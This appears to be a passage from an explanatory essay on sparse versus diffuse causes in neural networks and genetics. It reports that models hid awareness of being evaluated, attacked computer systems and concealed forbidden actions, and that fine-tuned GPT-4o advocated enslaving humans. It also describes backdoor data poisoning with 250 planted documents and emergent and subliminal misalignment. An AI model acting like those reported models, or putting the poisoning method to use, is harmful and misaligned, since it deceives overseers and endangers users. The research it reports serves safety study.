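
Removing parts one at a time can be a misleading way to measure how much each contributes. Suppose two parts, A and B, together produce a score of 2 for the right answer. The table shows three ways they might combine.

| How A and B combine | Both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
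| Both are necessary | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The effects of the two single removals add up to 2 in the first case, 0 in the second and 4 in the third, although A and B together contribute 2 in every case. A researcher who removed only one part at a time would miss both A and B in the second case. Interchangeable training documents cause the same problem, but testing parts in pairs takes much less compute than retraining a model without each pair of documents.

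When Wang and colleagues removed the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small, other heads that had contributed little before took over much of the copying. Such compensation hides how much the removed heads contributed, and measuring only whether the answer is right hides even more. If ten parts each add 0.5 to the correct answer's score, it scores 5. If its nearest rival scores 3, removing any three parts leaves the correct answer ahead, but removing any five puts the rival ahead.

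How important a part appears also depends on the inputs used to test it. Li and colleagues took the small Transformers they had trained to classify strings of brackets and forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removed whatever the heads had been detecting. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on strings like those in training, but often changed substantially on the new kind of string. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones, but they did not identify these circuits. A part that seems unimportant on familiar inputs may therefore determine how the model generalizes.

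### Different parts, same behaviour

Different circuits can sometimes reproduce the same behaviour. In the table's second case, A alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does B alone, so two researchers could publish circuits that each have 100% faithfulness but share no parts. Looking for the smallest circuit doesn't settle which is right, because each has one part. Including every part that can contribute gives a count of two. The count therefore depends on whether the goal is to find enough parts to reproduce the behaviour or all the parts that can contribute to it.

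Models that behave alike can also differ inside. In a properly nested string, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point. Li and colleagues found two kinds of attention head that track where this condition fails. One kind always gives more weight to the positions where it fails. The other does so only if the condition also fails at the end of the string, and otherwise gives more weight to the positions where it holds. Models with either kind usually followed the nesting rule.

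The two kinds of attention head had opposite effects. When Li and colleagues disabled attention patterns in models with the first kind, the models followed the nesting rule less often. In models with the second kind, disabling them made the models follow the rule more often, so those heads had been interfering with it. Finding a head of the second kind was still good evidence that the model had learned the rule. Researchers may therefore be able to predict how a model will generalize without correctly identifying the causes, at least for small models where they can compare hundreds of training runs.

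### Whether full reverse engineering is possible

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network may have no short description, even though its architecture, objective and learning rule do. The arithmetic circuit gives this view some support. Llama3-8B has more than 400,000 neurons, so one line about each would fill several thousand pages without explaining how the neurons work together. But Lillicrap and Kording's argument concerns accounts that a person can hold in mind. AI agents now write and test descriptions of neurons, so a very long account might still be useful to someone who can search it or run experiments on it.

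*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that full reverse engineering is still viable. It cites increasingly simple circuits that pass strict tests, including those from the sparse-weight work, and argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what a network is actually doing. Cammarata is also optimistic, because if neurons are already legible, researchers can study a network directly instead of first translating it into features. However, the sparse circuits come from small models and simple tasks, and the neuron studies mostly concern single parts, so neither yet provides a complete account of a large model's behaviour.

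Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now tries to solve specific safety problems directly and measures its progress by experiment. One reader objected in a comment that judging research by its expected impact can discourage important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their discoveries. This dispute is about which work to prioritize now, and a team could choose practical work even if it thought a complete account was possible.

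Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. He also gives two practical reasons for the change. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less. Investigators also needed to know why, in specific incidents, models had attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions.

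*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's internal activity into text. The method uses two copies of the model. The first writes a description of a snapshot of the activity, and the second tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the activity. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed that the model had sometimes registered that it was being evaluated without mentioning this in its output.

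Such a description is much shorter than a circuit, but it summarises the model's state at one point in the calculation rather than listing the parts that produced that state. Training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked important findings with other methods. Lindsey says that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

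Text may also describe some of a model's activity better than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) found a limited set of internal representations that a model can report on and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an example of automatic processing, since the model's explanation did not match its method. If translation into text works mainly for what a model can report, it could help investigators understand many decisions but leave most of the underlying calculation unexplained.

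## When a single cause has a large effect

Height has thousands of known genetic causes, yet a single mutation in the gene ACAN usually makes a person short. Single mutations also cause many diseases. Anyone who inherits two copies of the sickle-cell variant of the gene HBB has sickle-cell disease, whatever the rest of their DNA contains. Mutations in LEP cause a deficiency of leptin, a hormone that regulates appetite, and mutations in HNF1A greatly disrupt blood sugar control. Single-gene diseases often affect the same measurements that many genes influence in polygenic traits.

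### People at the extremes

In *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, Souaiaia, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such large causes in 74 traits, including blood measurements, body size and cognitive tests. They used data on up to 369,132 people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank. For each trait, they ran a GWAS on half of the people and used the results to calculate polygenic scores for the other half.

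The scores included only common variants. If these variants matter equally across the whole range of a trait, the average score should rise in a straight line as the trait rises. But if some people are in the top 1% because of one rare variant, their scores will be fairly ordinary, which will pull the average for the top 1% below the line.

Of the 74 traits, 68 departed from the line in the top 1%, the bottom 1% or both. Among the 148 extreme groups, 98 had average scores significantly closer to the middle than the line predicted. Another ten had scores further from the middle than predicted, perhaps because of interactions. The average departure was about 0.01 standard deviations for the most extreme 10% of people, 0.18 for the most extreme 0.5%, and 0.33 for the most extreme 0.1%.

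An illness or a faulty measurement could also give someone with an ordinary score an extreme value. Souaiaia and colleagues tested for rare variants directly by adding those they could identify to the scores, which was possible for the traits behind 66 of the 98 groups. The departure shrank in 56 of these groups, but the reduction was statistically significant in only 11, where it averaged about half. Rare variants therefore explain part of the pattern, and Souaiaia and colleagues expect environmental causes and measurement error to contribute too.

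These effects are hard to see in population averages. Adding the rare variants increased the share of variation that the scores explained by only 11.6% in relative terms, but it increased the odds ratio for being in an extreme 1% by 71.7%. That odds ratio compares people with the most extreme scores to everyone else.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose one person in 1,000 carries a variant that raises a trait by three standard deviations. The variant explains only about 0.9% of the variation because so few people carry it. But 46% of carriers are more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, compared with about 0.1% of non-carriers, so about a third of the people above that level carry the variant.

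Even when a person's trait is extreme, it probably often has no single large cause. Souaiaia and colleagues simulated a trait under strong natural selection, which keeps variants with large effects rare. About 28% of people in the extreme 1% carried a variant with an effect large enough to put them there by itself, compared with about 1% in simulations without selection.

### A small dataset with a broad effect

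The best-known case of a small cause with a broad effect in language models is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave harmfully in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and sometimes advocated enslaving humans.

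According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and did not appear with secure code. It also did not appear when the data presented the insecure code as educational, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects. Training on wrong answers led to broad misalignment in every subject, while training on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

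Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues measured how often this happens in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. When they fine-tuned the models on good answers from the same fields instead, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned.

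The single cause in these experiments is a whole dataset. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers (1,500) or 75% of the code answers (4,500) were bad. Each example may therefore contribute very little. The dataset counts as one cause because its examples push the model in the same direction and a developer can include or remove them together.

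### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Far fewer examples can be enough when someone plants them deliberately, which is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used data poisoning to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase. Their phrase made the model write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, but 100 were not.

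The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. If the effect had depended on the documents' share of the training text, the same effect in the largest models would have required over 5,000 documents.

A likely reason is that ordinary text rarely or never contained the phrase, so it gave the models little evidence against the planted pattern. In a related experiment, however, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

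The threshold between 100 and 250 documents also shows that their effects were not additive. A researcher who deleted the documents one at a time could have missed the whole group, as with interchangeable documents. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

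In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no apparent connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned another model, the student, on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to name the teacher's. The effect appeared in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training on numbers from a misaligned teacher could also make students misaligned.

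Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models trained from different starting weights, and proposed a mathematical reason. A simplified version supposes that the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by d. Let g be the gradient of some output, such as the score for a particular number. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by η(g · d)g, where η is a small positive step size. The movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

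η(g · d)g · d = η(g · d)²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any subject therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them. If the student has different starting weights, its gradient is also different, so the argument no longer applies. Even with a shared start, the argument doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait.

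Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a shared base model helps subliminal learning but is not necessary for it. They trained students on number sequences and counted those that preferred the teacher's animal more than every control model did. Among Pythia students with the same base model as the teacher, 97% exceeded every control, and the median increase in preference was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and data order differed, 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points.

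In a second set of experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. These probabilities convey information more directly because they can include those of animal names. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded those names in one version of the experiment.

Subliminal learning can also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the model's standing instructions. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in 13% without any. Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so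 LoRA is not essential. But some of their strongest results came after long training that also made the models worse at predicting text.

### Trigger and disposition

OpenAI applied the goblin reward only with the Nerdy personality, but the reward increased creature words by nearly the same proportion without that personality. The investigation also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

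A small change can have a broad effect if it acts on something the model already learned in pretraining. Pretraining text includes villains' speeches and sarcastic bad advice, so a model has to learn to write in styles like these to predict the text well. Fine-tuning on insecure code may then make the model more likely to write like a malicious character, and such characters say harmful things about many subjects besides code.

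The trigger is the change that brings out the behaviour, such as 6,000 insecure answers, and the disposition is what that change acts on, such as the ability to write like a villain. The trigger is sparse because it is a single dataset or reward, but the disposition is probably diffuse because so many stories, scripts and forum posts could have contributed to it.

The fine-tuning data and the pretraining corpus are both causes, but they explain different things. The fine-tuning data explain why the model suggested a bank robbery when the original model would not have. The pretraining corpus may explain why a model pretrained only on recipes would not have suggested one, even after the same fine-tuning. Identifying the fine-tuning data as the trigger therefore briefly explains the first difference but leaves the second almost entirely unexplained.

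Ordinary training could easily use a disposition in this way. Each bad answer in the dataset nudges the weights towards making that answer more likely. If strengthening one existing feature makes all 6,000 answers more likely, the nudges towards it add up, whereas a change that helps with only one answer gets a nudge from only that example.

Wang and colleagues found features that fit this explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active after fine-tuning and responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features with the strongest effects were related to sarcasm.

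### Tests of the explanation

If the disposition exists before the harmful fine-tuning, researchers should be able to activate it without harmful data. Vetter and colleagues did this in all four models they tested. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In Qwen2.5-7B, the most effective feature made only 16% of answers misaligned, less than fine-tuning did. Of the 126 features they selected as likely candidates, 25 produced misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. Different features produced different kinds of misalignment, so the disposition is probably several related tendencies rather than one.

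The results also partly fit a rival explanation: *Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of safety training. Vetter and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning weakened features for refusals, safety advice and the assistant's identity. Strengthening one of these features in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the misalignment rate from 23% to under 2%. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that never had safety training.

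The disposition explanation also predicts that a small amount of training could reverse the change. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misalignment in their insecure-code model by training it on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. So the broad misalignment is at least partly separate from the tendency to write insecure code.

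The origin of the disposition is harder to establish. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated the harmful features, and found many pages about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on these human-written pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. Training on questions and answers that another model wrote, using the same pages as inspiration, produced a rate of up to 10.8% with few incoherent answers. Questions and answers inspired by random pages had a weaker effect.

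The subject of the text therefore matters, and so does either its format or the fact that a model wrote it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant role, which a question-and-answer format would do more directly than a web page. They did not show that the pages created the features during pretraining. To show that, they would have to pretrain models with and without such pages.

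Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, varied the pretraining data, using small models and an artificial language. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer. After pretraining, they trained the model to give the first kind, then fine-tuned it to give the second kind for one task in one subject, and measured how far this spread to other subjects. For the hardest task, raising the share of second-kind answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased the spread from about 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%.

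The pretraining data affected how far a change spread for one task but hardly at all for another. The lowest share of the second kind of answer was still nearly a third, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model has not been trained on that kind at all.

Misalignment also spreads in a pattern that a single switch between good and bad behaviour would not produce. In experiments with ordinary language, Askin and colleagues found that it spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A model trained to give bad medical advice, for example, was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. Similarly, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can acquire traits related to the teacher's, and that these traits form clusters.

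Tang and colleagues found further evidence that pretraining matters when they used partly trained models as teachers and students. Students that had completed only 2,000 of 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost none of the strong preferences of teachers from later in pretraining, but teachers from that same early stage could influence later students. Something that develops during pretraining therefore makes a student receptive, though it could be general skill with language rather than a specific disposition.

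The explanation fits poisoning less well, because the planted documents created a new link between a phrase and an output, and the model otherwise behaved normally. A few documents can therefore have a large effect on one narrow behaviour without activating a broad disposition.

### Which causes get found

These cases don't show how common large causes are, because large causes are easier to find. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 odd behaviours each have one large cause and the other 950 have many small ones. If investigators explain 80% of the first group and 1% of the second, they will have about 50 explanations, 40 of which involve a single large cause. That is about 80% of the solved cases, although only 5% of all the behaviours have such a cause.

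Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it readily, and only had to compare a model before and after a short period of fine-tuning.

Tests of attribution methods have a similar bias, because researchers often plant the causes themselves. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted causes because real corpora don't come with a list of the true ones. Even with planted causes, several existing methods did badly. In the backdoor test, planted examples made up at most 24% of any existing method's ten highest-ranked training examples. The paper's new method found nearly all of them, but that doesn't show how well it would work on a behaviour with thousands of weak causes.

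Some large causes may also go unnoticed. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger phrase. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but tests of the model's answers still found no misalignment. The number of known cases could therefore be too low, even if large causes are overrepresented among them.

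Choosing the behaviours before anyone knows their causes, and counting the failures as well as the successes, would give a better estimate. Souaiaia and colleagues came close to this by applying one test to all 74 traits, although they had first excluded traits with unsuitable data. Feldman and Zhang similarly checked a whole test set for image classifiers and found a single highly influential training image for about 3% of the test images.

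## Whether grouping the causes makes the list short

The emergent misalignment in GPT-4o has 6,000 causes if we count each training example separately, but only one if we count the dataset as a whole. Other long lists of causes might shrink in the same way if researchers could find groups of documents, genes or internal parts that act together.

### When a group can stand in for its members

Let x₁ to xₙ be the causes of an outcome, with each x equal to 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent. The outcome is some function F of all of them. Grouping replaces the causes with a few totals, T₁ to Tₘ, each of which counts how many members of one group are present. Nothing is lost if there is a function G such that

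F(x₁, …, xₙ) = G(T₁, …, Tₘ)

In other words, any two selections of causes with the same totals must give the same outcome. A researcher can test this by swapping some members of a group for others and checking whether the outcome changes.

Suppose 1,000 documents state the year a library opened, and each one in the corpus raises the model's score for the correct year by 0.01. Any 400 of them raise the score by 4, so the number of these documents in the corpus can replace a list of 1,000 causes. That number is also enough when the effects aren't additive, such as when the model learns the year from any 50 of the documents.

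Suppose a group contains two documents about the library. One gives the right year and raises the score by 3, while the other gives a wrong year and lowers it by 2. The group's total effect is +1, which doesn't show the effect of either document. Splitting the group in two would solve the problem, but the researcher would first have to find out which document raises the score and which lowers it.

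The loss is easy to calculate if the effects w₁ to wₙ are additive and coin tosses decide which causes are present. The share of the outcome's variance that the total explains is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / [n × (w₁² + … + wₙ²)]

For the two library documents, this is 1/(2 × 13), or about 4%. It is 100% if all the effects are equal. For eight causes with effects of 8, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 54%, so a count can lose a lot even when all the effects have the same sign.

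Weighting each cause by its own effect avoids this loss. The weighted total predicts any additive outcome perfectly, and a polygenic score is an estimate of such a total. But calculating the total requires every weight, so the list is no shorter. Grouping makes an account shorter only if people can describe the groups without listing each member and its effect.

### From genes to programs

In *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) tried to group the genes that affect red blood cells. Their main trait was the average amount of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, in each cell. A GWAS of this trait had 634 independent hits.

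They combined two kinds of data. The first came from 454,787 people in the UK Biobank and showed how much rare variants that disable a gene raise or lower haemoglobin. The second came from an experiment on a line of human leukaemia cells, in which other researchers had suppressed 9,867 genes, one per cell, and measured how the activity of the remaining genes changed. The cell data indicate which other genes might be responsible for a disabled gene's effect on haemoglobin.

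Ota and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the genes into 60 programs, sets of genes whose activity tends to rise and fall together. One program makes haemoglobin, and several others belong to stages of cell division. They then looked for each program's regulators, the genes that change the program's activity when suppressed. They predicted a regulator's effect on haemoglobin by multiplying its effect on each program by that program's effect on haemoglobin and adding up the results.

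The final model needed only five programs and three sets of regulators. It offers a simple explanation for why the gene SUPT5H has one of the largest effects on the trait. SUPT5H activates haemoglobin production and inhibits both a stage of cell division and autophagy, the process by which cells break down their own parts, and all three changes increase haemoglobin.

The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 43 of 59 genes with large effects, or 73%, where guessing would get 50%. In tests on genes left out of the fitting, several programs together explained much more of the variation in gene effects than any single program. These results are well short of explaining the trait's heritability, since the direction of an effect is much easier to predict than its size. Ota and colleagues also chose the cut-off for a large effect partly because it gave the best fit, although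 other cut-offs gave similar results.

The groups also worked less well for common variants, which account for most of the heritability of a typical trait. Ota and colleagues took the 200 genes with the strongest evidence of regulating HBA1, a haemoglobin gene. These genes had 6.3 times the usual odds of being a hit in the study of disabling variants, but only 2.1 times the usual odds of being near a GWAS hit.

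One program, which copies DNA before cell division, posed a problem like that of the two library documents. Its regulators, the genes that increase its activity, tend to raise haemoglobin, while the genes in the program tend to lower it. Suppressing a regulator changes how long cells spend copying DNA, whereas suppressing a gene in the program seems to disrupt division, which leaves fewer, larger cells with more haemoglobin in each. A single group of "DNA-copying genes" would have mixed the two effects, so Ota and colleagues modelled the regulators and the program's genes separately.

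In the autophagy program, the regulators had a strong effect on haemoglobin, but the program's own genes had no effect on average. Ota and colleagues suggest that the activity of these genes reflects how much autophagy is happening but does not cause the change in haemoglobin.

Jonathan Pritchard, who helped propose the omnigenic model and co-led this study, says in Gladstone Institutes' *Genomic Maps Untangle the Complex Roots of Disease* that "we really need to focus on the network" to understand complex traits. But the relevant network differs between tissues. The leukaemia cells were a good model for red blood cells but not for other blood cells such as lymphocytes, so many traits would need their own experiment.

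### Scoring data by an internal direction

Researchers who study language models have started to group causes by their effects inside the network. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, began with a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to an "evil" persona. They used the ordinary influence formula, but replaced the model's output with

f = v · a

where a is the internal activity on a test prompt and v is the chosen direction. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (2, 1), then f is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1, or 2. A training example gets a high score if training on it would increase f. The aim is to find examples that make the model more evil in general, whereas ordinary influence functions often favour examples that share words with one particular answer.

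Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and maths solutions with mistakes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They ranked the examples, removed those at the top or bottom, and retrained the model. Another model then rated the answers for evil on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the top-ranked examples substantially lowered the rating in every case, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on the full set. For insecure code, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, reports ratings of roughly 1% with the full dataset and 10% with the selected examples in its summary of *Concept Influence*.

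Part of that increase may come from leaving out the harmless half of the data. In OpenAI's earlier experiments on GPT-4o, misalignment appeared only once 75% of the code examples were bad, so a half-harmless dataset should have a weak effect. A fairer comparison would use an equally small random sample of the insecure examples. But Kowal and colleagues report that some flawed examples had more effect than others, so the ranking probably did more than separate good code from bad.

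A much faster method measures how strongly each example activates the evil direction before any fine-tuning. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. It often worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful maths examples, apparently because a wrong sum can make a model more evil without strongly activating the evil direction itself.

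In a test on real data, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned another Qwen model on conversations written by volunteers. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to 2.3. When trained on only the 5% of examples that the low-compute method rated safest, the model also scored 67, but its evil rating was 0.8. The lower evil rating could be partly due to the smaller amount of training, because the rating generally rose with the amount of data.

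### Tracing an attention head to its training data

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) asked which training data create a particular part of a network. They mainly studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. They measured how well a head did this and estimated how much each training passage affected that measure, considering only the head's own weights.

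They then retrained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, through the period when these heads normally form. Blocking the models from learning from the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random passages had almost no effect.

Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive. They included tables, computer code, markup for web data and mathematical documents, and meaningless strings of repeated letters. "Repetitive text" is a much shorter description of these passages than a list of them.

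Chen and colleagues also came close to testing whether the members of this group are interchangeable. They replaced the influential passages in steps 1,400 to 1,500 of training with influential passages from earlier or later steps. The induction heads developed much better than with random replacements, whichever period the new passages came from. Passages they had selected for one head also affected the others.

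In a further test, the researchers had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential passages and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the head scores by 10–16% in the four models. Patterns found with the smallest model helped the largest model more (9.8%) than patterns found with the largest model itself (2.6%). The models showed no clear loss of general language ability or factual knowledge.

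The short description left something out, however. In the smallest model, the artificial text worked better than natural passages when Chen and colleagues added up to 50,000 examples, but natural passages worked better at 100,000. They suggest that the artificial text ran out of variety. If so, the outcome depends on the variety of the repetitive text as well as the amount.

The causes within the group were also spread across many passages. The top 10% of passages accounted for up to half of the positive influence, yet the heads still developed to some extent when the model could learn from only a random 5% of passages. Models with and without the influential passages eventually reached similar scores, so these passages affected how soon the heads formed more than whether they formed. Almost any large sample of ordinary text seems to contain enough repetition for the heads to form.

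This method works best for a part whose job researchers already understand, and most behaviours have no such part. It also ignores indirect effects, such as data that improve an earlier head on which the induction head depends. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to models with one and seven billion weights, but didn't retrain them to check the results.

### A simplified model of refusal

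Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the approach to refusal, for which they had no known circuit to start from. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about three billion weights. From the 12,288 features in a sparse autoencoder, they kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted the equation

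tendency to refuse ≈ W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + … + W₇₅x₇₅

where each x is the strength of a feature and each W is its weight. The tendency to refuse was the log-probability that the model would begin its answer with "I can't". The table compares the equation's accuracy on new requests with the accuracy of always guessing the more common response.

| Requests | Always guessing the more common response | Equation with 75 features |
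|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful, with equal numbers refused and answered | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |

The 75 features therefore leave most of the model's decisions unexplained. Some weights are also misleading. In five of six versions of the equation, the feature with the largest weight towards refusal responded to general requests for information, which the model was less likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues think this feature was correcting for others in the equation.

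To attribute refusal to data, they took one training step on each of 200 examples and calculated how the 75 weights would change. Half the examples were refusals of harmful requests and half were helpful answers to harmless ones. Single examples often affected unrelated features. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as intended. But it also made a feature for describing religious and ethnic groups count more towards refusal, and a feature for copyright questions count more towards answering.

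Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that seemed to affect the wrong features and fine-tuned the model on the rest. On 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the model trained on all 200 examples responded correctly 79.5% of the time. When people reviewed the flagged examples and chose which to remove, accuracy rose to 84.0%. An automatic rule raised it to only 80.0%.

The gain of 4.5 percentage points amounts to nine more correct answers. The model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 38 to 28, and its refusals of harmful requests fell from 97 to 96. The original model was right 85.0% of the time, although it refused only 74 of the harmful requests. Habibi and colleagues used a single training seed and did not test removing the same number of examples at random. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the change in the dataset's size and mix.

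### Skills as units

Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed a more ambitious grouping in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They supposed that everything a language model knows consists of separate skills, called quanta, such as facts and procedures, each of which a model has either learned or not learned. Models learn the most frequently used skills first, and larger models learn more skills.

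They also supposed that frequency of use follows a power law, so the share of predictions that need the kth most used skill is proportional to 1/k¹⁺ᵃ. The shares for all skills beyond the nth then add up to a total roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ. If a model has learned the first n skills, and each missing skill adds the same loss whenever a prediction needs it, the model's avoidable loss is also roughly proportional to 1/nᵃ. This matches the smooth fall in loss as models grow, even though the model learns each skill all at once.

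The exponent a determines how long the list of skills must be. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models and found an exponent of about 0.083, leaving out the largest model because it did not fit the curve. If every skill takes up the same number of weights, a has the same value. Halving the avoidable loss would then take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many skills, and reducing it by 10% would take 3.6 times as many. The table shows what this exponent implies for someone listing skills starting with the most used, if each prediction needs only one skill.

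| Skills on the list | Share of predictions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 46% |
| 1 million | 70% |
| 1 billion | 83% |

Reaching 90% would take about 600 billion skills. No current model could have learned that many separately, so the list for a real model would be much shorter. If a skill took up 10,000 weights, for example, a model with 10 billion weights could hold a million skills. Reading a million descriptions at one per minute would take almost two years. That is far more manageable than reading the influential passages of a large corpus, but the list is still long.

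The table is also optimistic, because most predictions seem to need several skills. Michaud and colleagues measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predicted individual word fragments. A few predictions improved suddenly at one size, and they called these "monogenic", like a trait that depends on one gene. Most improved at several sizes, which suggests that they are "polygenic", meaning they depend on several skills. If a prediction needs five skills, and each independently has a 70% chance of being on the list, the list will contain all five only 17% of the time.

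The evidence for the hypothesis is strongest in artificial tasks. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while their average loss fell smoothly. For real language models, the researchers grouped predictions that would change the weights in similar ways, and tentatively found that the group sizes roughly followed the expected power law.

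Later work has supported some parts of the hypothesis and questioned others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis accurately predicts how loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the hypothesis to models that see the same corpus several times. Repetition adds no new rare skills, so the number of skills a model can learn depends on both its size and the amount of distinct text. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the groups researchers have found often don't correspond to interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent and additive.

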